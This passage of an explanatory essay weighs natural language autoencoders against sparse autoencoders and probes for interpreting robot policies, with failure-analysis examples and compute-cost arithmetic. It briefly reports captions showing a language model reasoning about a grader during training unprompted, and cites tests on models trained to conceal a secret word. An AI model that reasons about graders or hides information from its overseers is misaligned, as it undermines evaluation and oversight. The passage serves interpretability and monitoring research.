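Only the NLA can describe an unexpected concept directly in words. An SAE can also find one, but a person has to examine the moments when a feature is active and guess what they have in common.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how this has helped with language models. Researchers checking Claude Opus 4.8 during training found cases where the captions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The researchers would have had to suspect such cases before they could find them with a probe.

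Suppose a robot misses the soup can in 20 rollouts, and captions mention glare on the lid in six of them but in only one of 20 successful rollouts. That difference is enough to suggest a test, even if the explainer is a poor detector of glare and may have missed it in many of the other 14 failures. A researcher could label glare in a few hundred images and train a probe to check whether the policy encodes it. They could then change the lighting in a simulator to test whether glare causes the misses.

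The test needs new rollouts because, across hundreds of phrases, a few will be more common before failures by chance, and an explainer that confabulates will add more false leads. Captions are also more likely to suggest some causes than others. They might mention glare or the wrong target but never mention that the wrist turned four degrees too far. In that case, an unnamed SAE feature that differs between successes and failures would be a better clue.

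### The cost of running an explainer

If a policy acts ten times a second and each caption has 100 tokens, describing one layer and one token position takes

10 × 100 = 1,000 tokens per second

Captioning all 18 layers of a backbone like π0.5's at that position would take 18,000 tokens per second. Captions of 500 tokens, like those from the Claude NLAs, would multiply either figure by five. A policy that carries out a full second of movement before computing again produces new hidden states only once a second, so captioning it would take 100 tokens per second for each layer and position.

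A probe on a vector of 2,048 numbers needs about 4,000 arithmetic operations. An explainer with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion per token, so a 100-token caption takes about 600 billion, roughly 150 million times as many as the probe. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that a probe and the intervention based on it increased π0.5's computing time by only about 1%.

Extra processors can help captions keep up with the policy, but they don't remove the delay if each caption is still written at the same speed. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, each caption takes two seconds, so 20 would have to be in progress at once, and each would describe a state from 20 actions earlier. Robot developers have met the same limit with policies that generate their movements as text. Zha and colleagues list such policies running at 0.2 to 4 times a second, while their own reaches 25 because it skips the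 text when the robot is running.

Continuous live monitoring should therefore use probes or named features. A caption could still help track something that changes slowly, such as which object the robot is heading for during a long reach, but it would usually come too late to stop a gripper from closing in the wrong place.

After a failure, the delay hardly matters. A 30-second rollout contains 300 states at one layer and position. Captioning them all would take 30,000 tokens, or ten minutes for one explainer writing 50 tokens a second. If a monitor raised an alarm, captioning only the five seconds before it would take 5,000 tokens. The researcher doesn't have to store every hidden state while the robot is running. They can recompute the states by rerunning the policy on the recorded camera images, instruction, joint readings and action expert's starting noise, so they can choose a layer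 after learning what went wrong.

Captioning only a few moments saves more, but can miss important information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested language models that had learned to conceal a word. Captions of their hidden states contained the word at only 14–27% of positions, so a single caption would usually have missed it.

Another way to reduce computation is to caption the average of several consecutive states. In tests on Qwen3-8B, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that this works for some information but not all. Captions revealed a secret word less often as the averaging window grew, because the word was mostly readable at the start of the model's reply. Signs that the model had invented information became easier to find as the window grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage.

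For a robot, a window of 16 steps would cover 1.6 seconds. The target object may stay the same throughout, so averaging the hidden states would preserve information about it. But a brief contact between the fingers and the can might affect only one of the 16 states, and averaging would then reduce that effect to a sixteenth of its original strength. A researcher reviewing a failed grasp could use wide windows for the approach and caption every step around the contact.
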